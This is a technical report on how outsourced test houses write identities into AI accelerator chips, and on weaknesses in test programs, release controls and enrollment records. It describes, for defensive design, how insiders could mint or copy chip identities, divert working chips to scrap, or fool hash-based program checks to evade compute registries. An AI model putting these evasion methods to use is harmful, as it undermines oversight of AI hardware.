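# Test programs, fuse writing and enrollment records at outsourced chip test houses

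## How an outside firm tests a chip and gives it an identity

Most companies that design advanced chips own no factory. Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom are all "fabless" designers, according to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), a survey of the American packaging industry. These companies send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For much of the industry, an outside firm then cuts up the wafers, puts the pieces into packages and finds out which ones work. Such a firm is called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) or a test house.

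Testing is mostly quality control, but the machines that test a chip can also write permanent data into it, and they are usually the first machines to exchange data with it. Designers therefore often use testing to give each chip a serial number and a cryptographic identity. This identity is a secret that the chip can use to prove over a network that it is genuine and which chip it is. Some proposals for governing AI hardware rely on these identities, for instance to keep a register of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. How reliable the identities are depends partly on what happens on the test floor.

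### From wafer to shipped part

An AI accelerator starts as one of perhaps sixty large dies, the rectangles of circuitry on a wafer 300 millimetres across. Its first test is wafer sort, which many firms call chip probe. A machine called a prober presses the wafer against a card of fine needles, which touch the metal contacts of one die. The tester, a computer-controlled cabinet of power supplies and signal generators, powers the die, sends it patterns of signals and compares the response with that of a working die. The test program, the software and data for that chip, sets which signals the tester sends and what counts as a pass. The tester records the result under the die's coordinates on the wafer, and the prober moves to the next die. If a die has a few broken cores, the designer can often disable them and sell the chip with the remaining cores.

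A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart, and the dies that passed go on to packaging, which is elaborate for accelerators. In 2023, Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre processors depended on a TSMC process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* describes a package in which several dies sit on a slab of silicon wiring, called an interposer, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the outside. One bad die can spoil a package full of good memory, so designers pay for testing before and after packaging. With CoWoS, the foundry does the packaging, so a chip may pass through two or three companies before anyone sells it.

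At final test, a robotic handler places each packaged chip into a socket, and the tester runs a longer program, often at more than one temperature. This is the first chance to check the finished connections between the dies and the package. Final test also sorts chips into grades by speed and power. In many designs the tester writes the chip's identity at this point, though some fuse writing can happen as early as wafer sort or after final test.

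Burn-in means running a chip hot, usually at raised voltage, long enough for weak parts to fail in the test house rather than in a data centre. An ordinary chip may need only a functional check before it ships. According to the Taiwanese investor magazine 理財周刊's *京元電子到處砸錢，還要赴美設廠，到底看到多少AI訂單？* (2026), AI chips also need long burn-in at high power because nobody wants a faulty part inside a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. TVBS News reported that AI chips' power draw had risen from roughly 3 kilowatts to as much as 8, and linked the rise to longer test cycles.

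System-level test comes last. The test house mounts the chip on a board that resembles the real product, starts it up and runs real software on it. *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices* (Electronic Design, 2026), written by an Advantest author, argues that this stage is becoming foundational as complex devices become more expensive to test. Advantest makes testers and has an interest in that view, but test houses are buying the equipment.

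The order varies. Some designers burn chips in before final test, some run final test both before and after burn-in, and cheaper chips skip stages. Where a chip gets its identity therefore depends on the product, and sometimes differs between two products of the same company.

After the last test, the test house may ship the chip straight to the designer's customer, which is called drop shipment. An edgar.tools summary of a February 2025 filing by the American test house Amkor lists services that run from wafer probe through final test to drop shipment. A designer who buys the whole service may never hold the chip, and then knows only what the test house sends it about that chip.

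### Who owns what on the test floor

The designer usually buys the wafers from the foundry and has them sent to the test house, which holds them on consignment, so the designer owns them from wafer sort to shipping. The foundry can also be the test house's customer. Under a memorandum that TSMC (2024) announced, TSMC will contract packaging and test services from Amkor at a planned plant in Peoria, Arizona. A designer who wants to inspect the test floor there may have to get that right through TSMC.

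The test house normally owns the tester at every stage. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a large Taiwanese test house, budgeted NT$23.3 billion (about $712 million) of its own money for facilities and equipment in 2025, and planned to spend 70 percent of it on final-test equipment and related tools such as handlers. Designers sometimes place their own testers at a test house. They commonly pay for the needle cards and socket boards that fit only their chip, and for the product-like boards used in system-level test.

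The designer owns nearly everything that matters to a chip's identity, but the test house's employees operate it. The test program generally belongs to the designer, even if the test house's engineers wrote it under contract, but the test house needs a working copy on its computers to run the tester. Contracts normally assign the test data to the designer too, though the test house's machines produce the data, its servers store them first, and its staff or software forward them.

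### Who tests AI accelerators now

KYEC comes up more than any other name in recent reporting on AI chip testing. Founded in 1987, it specialises in testing, and by September 2024 it was expanding its plant at Tongluo in Taiwan to meet the needs of Nvidia and other customers (Taipei Times, 2024). In March 2025 it was still only considering a production line in the United States (Taipei Times, 2025).

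KYEC (2026) announced that a plant in Singapore had started work on May 22, 2026, with equipment for wafer sort, final test, burn-in and system-level test. The plant would test high-performance AI products, among other chips. On July 10 the company approved up to $1.4 billion for an American plant, which Wang (2026) describes in *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity* as its largest overseas expansion. The Washington Examiner's *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that KYEC had not yet given a site or a construction period.

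On October 13, KYEC disclosed an agreement with an Nvidia subsidiary. Under the terms reported by 黃 (2026) in *輝達預付資金助美國擴產！京元電簽測試產能合作協議 同步取消3億美元背書保證*, Nvidia pays in advance, and KYEC and its American subsidiary AeternZ build test capacity in the United States and reserve it for Nvidia. Testing fees are then deducted from the prepayment, and the agreement ends when the balance reaches zero. KYEC did not disclose the amount, the scale of the plant or a starting date. In November, its general manager, Gauss Chang, said that the plant, now planned for Texas, was on schedule, according to Wang (2026) in *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*.

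Other claims about KYEC are plausible but come only from press reports, not from disclosures by KYEC or the chip designers. 理財周刊 reported in September 2026 that AI could reach about 70 percent of KYEC's business in 2026, citing market data rather than the company. It also reported that a change to the cooling design had delayed the first tests of Nvidia's Rubin chips to the end of the third quarter, and that chips for Google, Amazon Web Services and Meta were adding to demand.

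In July 2026, Amkor (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Nvidia worth $1.5 billion. Nvidia would prepay part of the cost of packaging capacity in Arizona, but Amkor did not state how much. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reported the prepayment itself as $1.5 billion, although Amkor gave that figure only for the agreement as a whole.

ASE, the largest company in the trade, also lists the full sequence of wafer probing, packaging and final test among its services. Its testing business grew 36 percent in 2025. ASE attributed the growth partly to leading-edge test but did not report AI accelerators separately. According to *NVIDIA announces historic AI supercomputer production in U.S*, a report carried by Yahoo Finance, Nvidia was working with Amkor and with SPIL, an ASE subsidiary, on packaging and testing in Arizona.

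Capacity is short everywhere. Wang (2026) reports in *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027* that it has tightened steadily since late 2025 and that designers have been locking in supply with orders that reach beyond 2027. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that by late October Nvidia had announced deals with six suppliers, including testing firms, for extra supply in 2027 and 2028.

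This probably matters for chip identities in two ways. A designer who cannot find spare testers elsewhere has little leverage over a test house with weak controls. Each new plant also adds a site, with newly hired staff, that needs the test program and perhaps the means to write identities. A plant in Texas would put the testers under American law, but the same company would still run them.

### What a chip's identity consists of

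A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit on the chip. Writing it permanently changes a tiny structure, so the bit cannot be reset. Some fuses disable faulty circuits, some record the chip's life-cycle state (the stage that determines which test and debug functions are open), and some hold its identity.

The device identifier is the public serial number in those fuses. Anyone who can query the chip may read it, and anyone may repeat it, so it proves nothing by itself.

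A chip proves its identity with its device key, a secret number that differs from chip to chip. The chip uses this key in calculations and, in a sound design, never outputs it.

Each device key has a matching public key, a number that can be shared with anyone because there is no practical way to compute the device key from it. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with its device key, and the verifier tests the signature against the public key. Because the number is different each time, a recorded reply will not pass a later check.

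That exchange shows that something holds a certain key, but not that it is a real accelerator. A certificate provides that assurance. It is a short file containing the chip's public key and usually its device identifier, along with the designer's signature over them, so a verifier who trusts the designer can trust the key. The designer endorses the chip by signing the certificate, based on an enrollment record, which is the data the test house sends to register the chip. The designer lists the chips it has endorsed in a registry.

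A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. If anyone alters the message in transit, the tag no longer matches. Unlike with a signature, anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both steps use the same key.

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without revealing them. Designers keep their signing keys in HSMs, and some put an HSM on the test floor inside a provisioning appliance, a server that supplies secrets or endorsements to chips through the tester. An HSM makes the key very hard to steal, but it gives much less protection when an authorised machine sends it the wrong thing to sign.

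### Minted identities, copied identities and unrecorded chips

Minting an identity means obtaining a valid endorsement for a key that no genuine, authorised chip holds. Suppose a chip fails final test and goes to scrap. An engineer could then generate a key pair on a laptop and file an enrollment record that combines the failed chip's serial number with the laptop's public key. If the designer signs the record, the laptop can pass for an accelerator.

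Copying an identity means making one chip's device key usable in a second place. Suppose the tester receives each device key from a server and writes it into the fuses, and a technician keeps the file. A year later, a computer in another country answers challenges with the key of a chip that is still in its buyer's rack. This is harder to notice than a minted identity because both the endorsement and the chip are real.

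An unrecorded chip is a genuine, working chip that leaves the test house without appearing in the designer's records. For example, if 42 chips pass testing but the log lists only 40, someone can take the other two without breaking any cryptography. Those two chips may have no valid endorsement, but they will compute just as fast without one unless the design prevents it.

A registry and a location check both need each identity to belong to exactly one chip. Ten thousand registry entries represent ten thousand accelerators only if no entry lacks a chip (minting), no two machines share an entry (copying), and every chip has an entry. Location checks are especially vulnerable to copying. In a location check, a server at a known place sends a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond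 puts the signer at most 150 kilometres away. But any machine with a copy of the device key can sign the reply, so one near the server can answer on time while the accelerator runs on another continent.

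## What goes into the test program

The test program is a package of source code, tables and a very large amount of signal data, along with at least one circuit board. The designer's engineers or a contractor put it together, and the test house loads it onto every tester that will run the chip.

### The parts of the package

The test flow lists the tests in order and sets the conditions for skipping one, repeating it or stopping. Each entry specifies a test, its settings and the step to go to if the chip fails. The flow calls the other parts of the program when needed.

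Signal patterns take up most of the space in a test program. A pattern is a long table in which each row, or vector, gives one symbol per pin for one tick of the tester's clock. Origen, an open-source toolkit for generating test programs, publishes a small sample pattern for an older Teradyne tester. It covers four pins of a chip's test port and uses 1 to drive a pin high, 0 to drive it low and X to ignore it. Real patterns also contain the values a good chip should send back.

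Design software generates most patterns from the chip's circuit and exports them in a standard text format, which engineers convert for the tester. Tessolve (2016), an Indian test-engineering firm, describes two stages in such a pattern. The pattern first programs the chip through the test port to open a path to the internal registers. It then shifts test values into long chains of those registers, pulses the clock and shifts the results out. This technique, called scan, can expose a key held in a register unless the designer has blocked the path. Two programmable-logic chips in Tessolve's projects needed patterns of more than 160 million and 250 million vectors.

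Levels and timing turn the symbols into electrical signals. Levels set the supply voltages and the voltage that counts as a 1. Timing sets the moment in each clock cycle when the tester drives or samples a pin. In an example from Origen's *UltraFLEX* guide, a supply sits at 0.9 volts within a range of 0.8 to 1.0, and a cycle lasts 10 nanoseconds. Engineers keep these values in tables because they run the same pattern at several voltages and speeds.

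Pass limits give the lowest and highest acceptable values for each measurement, such as a supply current or a clock frequency. They are usually stored in a spreadsheet, separate from the code.

Binning rules convert a chip's test results into a bin number, which the prober or handler uses to sort the chip. An IEEE working paper on binning describes bin numbers from 0 to 999, with each final bin marked good or bad and an "otherwise" bin for chips that no rule covers. Accelerators need more elaborate rules because a chip with a few dead cores may still sell. A talk in the programme of Teradyne's user group explains how to sort an AI chip by which cores have failed, using results from wafer sort, final test and runs at three temperatures. The test program for a later stage therefore needs the earlier results, either from the chip's fuses or from a database.

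The fuse map is a table that lists the name, address and width of each group of fuses and the source of its value. Some values, such as a product code, are the same on every chip. Others, such as the list of disabled cores, depend on the test results. A few, such as the device identifier, must be unique. The map usually starts as a spreadsheet or a structured text file from the designer's tools. The fuse-writing routine is code that delivers the values to the chip, often through a pattern with blanks that the tester fills in each time.

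Large chips contain small processors that can do part of the testing. For these chips, the package includes firmware, a compiled binary file that the tester loads into the chip's memory. Firmware can test memories, report results and write fuses from inside the chip. The share of such software is growing. Another Teradyne talk describes running real application workloads on the tester over PCI Express, the connection an accelerator uses inside a server.

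Some code in the test program calls outside servers, for example to request the next device identifier, fetch a secret from a provisioning appliance or upload an enrollment record. It needs a network address and a credential, often a password or certificate in a configuration file. Testers commonly have network connections for other purposes too. According to Advantest's *Client configuration and license management*, the company's tester software reads the test program at startup, determines which licensed features the program needs and contacts a licence server.

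The hardware consists of a probe card, which holds the needles for wafer sort, and a load board, which holds the sockets for final test. Tessolve describes a 30-layer load board, 14.25 by 11 inches, that tested two chips at a time and had a core supply rated for 60 amps. Many boards store an identification number in a small memory so the program can check that the operator has mounted the right board.

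### Programs for the V93000 and the UltraFLEX

Advantest's V93000 and Teradyne's UltraFLEX are the two main tester families for large digital chips. The V93000 runs software called SmarTest, now in version 8, and the UltraFLEX runs IG-XL. SmarTest and IG-XL store the same parts of a test program in different forms.

| Part | V93000 (SmarTest 8) | UltraFLEX (IG-XL) |
|---|---|---|
| Test flow | Readable text file | Worksheet |
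| Test code | Java source, compiled to run | Visual Basic or C# source, sometimes compiled libraries |
| Patterns | Compiled binary files | Text source, compiled to binary |
| Levels and timing | Readable text files | Worksheets |
| Pass limits | Spreadsheet | Worksheet |

A V93000 program looks like an ordinary software project, and Advantest's introductory course on SmarTest 8 requires knowledge of Java and Linux. Even an outsider can easily follow the flow files. Origen's guide to SmarTest 8 shows a main flow that skips one group of tests and runs another by setting the parameter ENABLE to 0 or 1. Anyone who can save that file can therefore switch off a group of tests by changing one character.

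An UltraFLEX program resembles a workbook, with separate sheets for the flow, the individual tests, the pin map, the voltage levels, the timing and the sets of patterns. A job list names the sheets that belong to one stage. In Origen's example, the job for final test combines a flow and a pin map with two sets of tests, their specifications and their patterns. Someone could change what the tester does by pointing the job at a different sheet, without editing any test.

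Teradyne advertises on its *IG-XL* page that engineers can edit a test and rerun it immediately because they don't need to compile their Visual Basic code. This helps when a new chip fails for no obvious reason, but it is a risk if engineers can still make such edits on a production tester. IG-XL added C# in version 10.40.10, according to Teradyne's *The Benefit of Using Design Patterns for C# Programming in IG-XL*.

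The form of the package also affects how well a reviewer can inspect it. Git, the version-control software, can't show individual edits to compiled IG-XL files. Teradyne's *Git and IG-Link* proposes keeping the source as text files and building the workbooks from them. Teradyne's *The Best Practice of Program Auto-gen and Audit* describes tools that generate a program from the designer's test plan and then compare the program with the plan. The comparison can catch tampering as well as mistakes, provided that the designer runs it on the copy the test house actually uses.

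### Encryption, signing and a home-made check

SmarTest supports at least some encryption, since one logging feature does not work on encrypted test flows, according to Advantest's licensing help. Encryption stops casual readers, but the tester has to decrypt the flow to run it, so a skilled person who controls the tester may still recover the contents.

Origen's *Class* reference on the pattern compiler for the UltraFLEX lists a "lock" option that stops people from turning a compiled pattern back into text or opening it in PatternTool, a pattern viewer. The option is off by default.

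If the designer signed the finished package, the tester could refuse to load any package whose signature did not match. Advantest's licensing help does not mention signed test programs, and neither does Teradyne's *Ensuring Your Semiconductor Test Equipment Is Protected from Rising Cybersecurity Threats*. That article covers antivirus scans, the removal of unneeded services and scans that compare the tester's computer with a known baseline. These measures protect the computer from malware, but a virus scanner is not designed to detect one changed limit in a test program. Either company may still offer signing and document it only in manuals for customers.

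Some engineers have built their own check, such as Tessolve's TP-Integrity for the V93000. At release, it computes a checksum for each flow, pin, level, timing, pattern, test-table and analog file. A checksum is a short number that changes if the file changes. In production, a test inside the program recomputes the checksums from the loaded files and rejects the chip if any differ. The comparison takes about 120 milliseconds on the first run. Later runs take 1.5 milliseconds because they only log the result, so a change after the first run may go unnoticed.

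A flag sets the program to debugging or production mode. In debugging mode, engineers can run a modified program, but it writes no fuses. In production mode, the program writes fuses, and a checksum mismatch fails the chip. Tessolve built the check to catch accidental changes, and it seems well suited to that. An insider could defeat it by changing a file and recomputing the checksums. The list of checked files also omits the compiled test code, which would normally contain the fuse-writing routine on a V93000.

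### A flow for one chip

The flow below is invented and much shorter than a real one. It runs at final test on an accelerator with up to 128 cores.

```
flow FINAL_TEST(chip):
    id = none

    # connect
    if not contacts_ok(chip):
        log(chip, id, bin = 90)        # 90: poor contact, try again
        stop

    # test
    power_on(chip, volts = 0.75)
    amps  = measure_idle_current(chip)
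    cores = count_good_cores(chip, pattern = "core_scan")

    # choose the bin
    if amps > 40:         bin = 80     # reject: too much leakage
    else if cores = 128:  bin = 1      # full product
    else if cores >= 112: bin = 2      # reduced product
    else:                 bin = 81     # reject: too few cores

    if bin is 1 or 2, and WRITE_FUSES is on:
        # write the identifier
        id = request_identifier(server)
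        write_fuses(chip, DEVICE_ID, id)

        # read back
        restart(chip)
        if read_fuses(chip, DEVICE_ID) is not id:
            bin = 82                   # reject: fuse error

    # log
    log(chip, id, bin)
    sort_into(bin)
```

The chip receives an identifier only after it passes, which keeps most identified chips out of the scrap. The exception is bin 82, whose chips passed every functional test and failed only at the fuses. These chips may work properly, so they should be guarded more closely than ordinary rejects.

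The last two lines are a weak point. If someone deletes the call to `log`, the handler still drops a working chip with a valid identifier into the tray of good parts. A safer flow would make the handler wait until the designer's server confirms the log entry.

### The harm from reading or altering each part

Reading the package does a different kind of damage from altering it. The ratings are rough and cover only chip identities, not the designer's commercial secrets.

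| Part | If someone reads it | If someone alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Test flow | Low: shows when fuse writing happens | High: can skip a check, a fuse write or a log entry |
| Patterns | Medium: may reveal how to open test modes | High: can read out internal data or write other fuses |
| Levels and timing | Low | Medium: can leave fuses badly written |
| Limits and binning rules | Low | High: can send working chips to scrap |
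| Fuse map and routine | Medium: shows where identity and debug settings sit | Severe: can write false identities or leave debug access open |
| Firmware | Medium, or severe if it contains a secret | Severe, unless the chip checks a signature |
| Server calls | High if they include a credential | Severe: can submit false enrollment records |
| Probe card or load board | Low | Medium: added wiring can record signals |

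A small edit to the test program can be enough to divert working chips. If an engineer lowers the leakage limit in the invented flow from 40 amps to 20, the tester will reject many good chips, and the log will correctly record that they failed the test. Anyone with access to the scrap can then collect working accelerators without anyone having to touch a key or a fuse.

For most chips, altering the test program does more harm than reading it, so a designer concerned about chip identities would gain more from signing the program than from encrypting it. However, a signature would cover only the released files. Advantest (2019) announced SmartShell, software that lets design tools connect to a V93000 tester over a network, send it patterns and modify them. This speeds up debugging, but while the connection is open, the tester can run patterns that were never in the released package.

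A secret is the main exception to this ranking. Someone who reads a device key can copy the chip's identity without altering anything.

### CWE-1297 and its recommended mitigations

The exposure of secrets to test houses is common enough to have its own entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses run by MITRE, an American non-profit. Three Intel employees submitted the entry, *CWE-1297*, in 2020. It applies to any product that fails to protect confidential information on the chip from the companies that assemble and test it.

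A chip reaches the test house before the designer has closed its debug and test modes, so the staff can see far more of it than a buyer can. Designers usually respond with strict non-disclosure agreements. MITRE lists three ways information can leak despite the agreements: a test house with many customers may share something by accident, an attacker may break into its computers, or an insider may steal the data. In MITRE's example, a pre-production chip's memory contains a key that unlocks every chip of that generation, and the test house leaks it by mistake.

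MITRE recommends that designers limit what a test house can extract through the test interfaces to the minimum it needs. Each unlock request should open only one chip, not the whole product line. Designers should also erase all secrets from the chip's permanent memory before handing it over, and secure all communication with the test house. MITRE rates these measures as moderately effective. It also advises testing finished silicon for leftover secrets whenever chips move between sites. Another MITRE entry, *CWE-1273*, covers the sharing of unlock credentials, including the tokens that open a chip's test functions.

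The advice to unlock one chip at a time is probably the most valuable, because it limits the damage from a leak that the designer failed to prevent. Erasing secrets works for those that were on the chip before it arrived, but it helps less with device keys, because many designers create or load them at the test house. CWE-1297 also focuses on information stored on the chip and gives no specific advice about secrets in the test program.

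### Where to keep a secret

If each chip needs a secret value in its fuses, the designer can put the value in the test program, have the tester fetch it from a server, or use a method that never exposes it to the tester.

Putting the secret in the test program is the easiest option. It needs no network and adds no waiting time, and an engineer can debug it with the usual tools. But every copy of the program then contains the secret, including backups and the copies on engineers' laptops. Some copies may also be held by another company, since Advantest's ACS Test Engineering (ACS TE-Cloud) offers program development on cloud-hosted machines. A leaked copy compromises every chip if they all share one secret, or the whole batch if the program holds a list of secrets.

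With a server, the program contains only a credential and the server's address. The server can release one secret per chip, count the requests and refuse any beyond the number of dies in the lot. This is a large improvement, but the secret still passes through the tester's memory on its way to the chip. Altered code could save it, and a careless logging setting could write it to a results file. The production line also depends on the server. Requests add delay, and Tessolve's figures suggest that milliseconds matter to test engineers. An hour's outage could idle a row of expensive machines. A provisioning appliance on the test floor shortens the delay, but it puts the server in the test house's building.

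The third choice is to have the chip generate its own device key and output only the public key. Alternatively, the server can encrypt the secret so that only the chip can decrypt it, but then the chip must already hold a key that the server trusts. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, similarly recommends built-in self-test for ordinary tests. The chip generates its own test patterns and checks its own responses, so the tester needs no direct access to the scan chains.

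Keeping the secret inside the chip takes more design work. The chip needs a good source of random numbers and working cryptographic circuits while engineers are still finding out whether it works at all. Its scan chains must not reach the key, even in the open test modes. A mistake in the circuits may require a new version of the silicon, whereas engineers can fix a mistake in the test program in an afternoon.

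Generating device keys on the chip seems worthwhile, since a test house cannot leak a key it never had. In many designs, server credentials and unlock tokens have to pass through the tester, so it is sensible to release them one chip at a time. On-chip generation prevents device keys from being copied through the tester, but false keys could still be enrolled. The tester still carries the public key from the chip to the designer, and an altered test program could send a different one.

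## Releasing the test program and controlling changes to it

An altered test program does harm only when a tester runs it, so designers and test houses follow a release procedure meant to ensure that each tester runs the program the designer approved. The procedure mainly guards against honest mistakes, such as testing a lot with last month's limits, and gives much less protection against tampering by the people who run the machines.

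The fullest public accounts come from test houses that handle chips for smart cards and similar security products. To get their sites certified, these companies publish a "site security target", which lists what they protect and how. They may follow different rules for AI accelerators.

### From the designer to the tester

The designer's test engineers usually write the program and debug it on their own tester or the test house's. Some designers supply only a specification, and the test house writes the program. *Presto Engineering Meyreuil Public Site Security Target* (Stempfel, 2021) describes a French test house that writes its clients' programs, including those that load secret data into chips. The designer's review matters more in that arrangement because test house employees wrote the fuse-writing routine.

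Both sides then check that the program gives matching results on their testers, using reference chips they have already measured, called correlation units. A notice from the chipmaker onsemi sets out the method for moving a product from one model of tester to another. Engineers number two chips and measure them 30 times at room temperature on the old tester, then measure the same two chips on the new one. The repeated measurements show how much readings vary on the same tester, so engineers can recognise a real difference between the two testers.

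Correlation on reference chips can reveal a badly calibrated power supply or a worn socket. It would miss added code that saves a copy of every secret, because that code would not change the measurements. Repeated runs also have to skip the fuse-writing routine, because a reference chip's fuses can be written only once.

At ASE's plant in Chungli, Taiwan, engineers do a trial run before a test program is formally released, according to *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023). Production starts only after the client accepts a sample lot. If ASE will also load data into the chips, it first sends the client loaded samples to check.

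Another test house, UTAC, divides the work more strictly at its Singapore plant when customers supply the program (UTAC, 2020). UTAC's product engineers try out the program, and if something looks wrong, they stop and send the customer their data. The customer then corrects the program and sends a new revision, so UTAC's engineers do not need to edit it.

The customer sends the program to the test house over an encrypted connection. UTAC gives each customer a separate login for its file-transfer server, which sits in a locked rack. UTAC also advertises dedicated encrypted channels for all test programs, not only those for security chips. Released programs for security chips then go onto a production server on an isolated network.

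To start a lot, a UTAC operator scans the barcode on the lot's paperwork. The scan is used to find the right program revision in a database, and the tester fetches that revision from the isolated server. The tester then requests the keys that go into individual chips from a "black box" server. The customer controls this server, and UTAC provides only the network and physical security.

ASE and Presto also load programs automatically, which removes a common source of error. Advantest promotes its factory-control software partly as a way to avoid manual selection errors.

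### Who can change what

The table gives the usual division of access. Contracts and local habits vary, and small sites often combine roles.

| Role | What they can normally change | Why they need access |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's test engineers, on site or remote | Any part of the program | They wrote it and have to fix it |
| Test house's product engineers | Limits, retest rules and hardware settings; the whole program if the test house wrote it | They keep the line running |
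| Operators | Nothing in the program; they choose the lot and start the run | They load and unload chips |
| System administrators | Any file, account or log on the testers and servers they run | They install, back up and repair computers |
| Tester makers' field staff | The tester's own software and calibration | They repair and upgrade testers |
| Data-analysis firms | Limits and sorting rules; sometimes the released version | They look for ways to pass more good chips |

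Access limits are clearest for operators. Roos Instruments, a tester maker, tells engineers to verify a program under an "Engineer" login and then mark it "released", which makes it visible to the "Operator" login. Operators can launch the program, but the software disables most other features for them. Any later edit requires a new version number.

System administrators are the hardest users to restrict, because they can reinstall the software that enforces everyone else's limits. A designer can keep them out of a server that it runs itself, like UTAC's black box, but it can't keep them out of the testers.

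Hsu warns that maintenance contractors may need to reach computers that hold sensitive data, and that normal protections may not work if the contractors use a special connection or their own tools. Teradyne has committed to an industry specification that covers network access, removable media, upgrades and replacement disks. Disk replacement needs controls because the new disk brings in software that someone has to check, and the old one may leave the building with test programs still on it.

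Data-analysis firms can also supply the software that distributes test programs. yieldWerx's *Test Program/Recipe Management* describes a tool that manages versions of test programs and pushes updates to test houses. Other tools change the outcome of a test without changing the program. Advantest's *Easy Convenient Operation Tools (ECOTS)* describes an operating interface that applies rules to test data in real time. One rule, dynamic part average testing, moves the pass limits as results come in, to reject chips that differ too much from the rest of their lot. If these rules are stored outside the test program, a checksum of the program does not cover them, and someone could cause good chips to be scrapped by editing a rule.

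### Why the program keeps changing

A released program usually changes soon. Engineers set the first limits from a small number of wafers, and after several thousand chips they can see which limits reject good parts. They adjust retest rules as sockets wear out, and a new probe card or load board may need different timing. onsemi added a second type of tester to balance the load between machines. Each new plant for AI chips will need its own correlation run and probably some local settings.

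Even a sensible change to the test program can corrupt chip identifiers. In the hypothetical flow from the previous section, the program retests chips with poor contact, which don't have identifiers yet. Suppose an engineer extends the retest to bin 82, whose chips failed when the tester read back their fuses. On the second run, the program requests another identifier and writes it over the first. Fuses can't be reset, so writing 0011 over 0101 leaves 0111, which matches neither of the identifiers the server issued for that chip.

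Test houses divide changes into minor and major. ASE handles minor changes itself and asks the client to acknowledge major ones. A team at the site classifies each change. A new leakage limit could easily be classified as minor, even the cut from 40 amps to 20 in the earlier example.

It seems better for the designer and the test house to agree on ranges in advance than for the designer to approve every edit, because a production line can't stop each time an engineer in another time zone is asleep. For example, the test house might be free to move the leakage limit between 38 and 42 amps but need the designer's approval to go outside that range. Any change to fuse writing, server calls, logging or retests after fuse writing should count as major.

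Engineers also need an engineering mode to find out why a chip fails. It typically lets them change a limit, skip or repeat a test, set a voltage by hand, continue after a failure and load a program that is not on the production server. The factory's production records may not include chips tested in this mode.

yieldWerx's tool keeps engineering, qualification and production releases apart and is meant to ensure that each lot runs in the right mode. Tessolve's check blocks fuse writing in debugging mode, but an engineer can change the flag that sets the mode. A stronger rule would sit on the designer's server, which could refuse identifiers for any lot not open for production. An engineer could still enter the number of a real lot, so the server also needs the limit on requests per lot described earlier.

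### What each control can and cannot stop

Checking the test program's version number can show that the wrong file is in use. It won't reveal an edit if the person who made it left the number unchanged. Roos Instruments' software addresses this by forcing a new number after each edit, but an administrator may still be able to change the file with another tool.

Checksums catch edits that keep the old version number. *Smart Factory Option* (Chanbonpin, Angeles and Celzo, 2025) describes such a check at a Texas Instruments plant in the Philippines, for the machines that inspect and pack chips after testing. A script on the server records a checksum for every recipe, which is a machine's settings file, and the system fails the lot if someone has altered the file.

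The Texas Instruments check usefully takes its reference values from the server, not from the machine under inspection. However, some older handlers at the plant lacked the necessary data connection, which limited the wider set of checks that includes this one. If the checksum is a simple one, a skilled attacker can also adjust the altered file until its checksum matches the reference value. A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum designed to make this infeasible.

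If the master copy is on a read-only server, testers can fetch programs but can't overwrite them, so a mistake on one machine does not spread to the rest. But somebody must be able to add new releases, and an attacker with that person's account can add a false one. The server also has no control over a program once a tester has copied it to its own disk or memory.

Two-person approval makes it harder for a lone insider to tamper with the test program. The certification rules that UTAC and Presto follow require that someone other than the developer accept each new item, and that the system log who made each change and when. Approval fails if the two people collude, if the reviewer approves without looking, or if the reviewer can't read the files, which is a problem with compiled patterns and code. Teradyne's IG-Review tool scans a program for common programming mistakes, but sabotage may not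 look like one. One approver should work for the designer, because two approvers from the same test house share an employer.

Signing the test program fixes the main weakness of home-made checksums, which is that an insider can change the program and recompute the checksum. The insider can't recompute the designer's signature, so signing protects the program during transfer, on the server and in backups. It does not help if the designer signs a bad program, and an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. To prevent the reuse of old versions, the designer could sign a short permit for each lot that states the one version allowed and an expiry date. But the tester would have to check the permit, and an administrator might be able to switch that check off.

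Remote monitoring lets a designer check test results instead of files. Teradyne's *Correlation and Production Software Solutions* describes a product that sends tester data to a remote location on a set schedule. Test logs commonly record the limits beside each measurement, so a designer who receives them can quickly spot a leakage limit of 20 amps. To hide the edit, the insider would have to falsify both the limit and the readings of the rejected chips.

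Small thefts are much harder to detect. If a lot has 25 wafers with 60 dies each, or 1,500 dies in total, and 70 percent normally pass, chance alone would make the number of good dies vary by about 18 from lot to lot (one standard deviation). Real lots vary more because defects cluster. An insider could therefore mark ten good chips as failures without making the lot's yield look unusual.

### Checking a program on someone else's computer

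A tester can report the correct hash without running the approved program. Suppose the designer approves program A and computes its hash, and before each lot the designer's server requests the hash of the program loaded on the tester. An administrator could run an altered program, B, and have the tester send the hash of A, since anyone who has seen that hash can repeat it.

A random challenge prevents the tester from reusing a stored answer, because the server sends a new random number each time and the tester has to hash it together with the program. But the reply only proves that the test house has A, which the designer already knew. The administrator can keep a copy of A on the disk, compute the answer from that copy and go on running B.

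Moving the check elsewhere on the tester doesn't help. If the check is part of the test program, file B can contain a false version of the check. If the designer installs a separate checking tool, it still relies on an operating system that the test house administers, and that system could give file A to the tool and file B to the tester software. Slides by Nelson (2016) on Advantest's T2000 tester show that engineers develop and store their test programs on its system controller, so a check run there would depend on the same computer where someone could alter the program.

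In ASE's site security target, Hsu lists test programs, probe cards and load boards among the protected assets but excludes the integrity of the machines used for testing. UTAC's site security target excludes it too. Both companies state that they have other measures for their machines, but a designer should not assume that a certificate covers the state of each tester.

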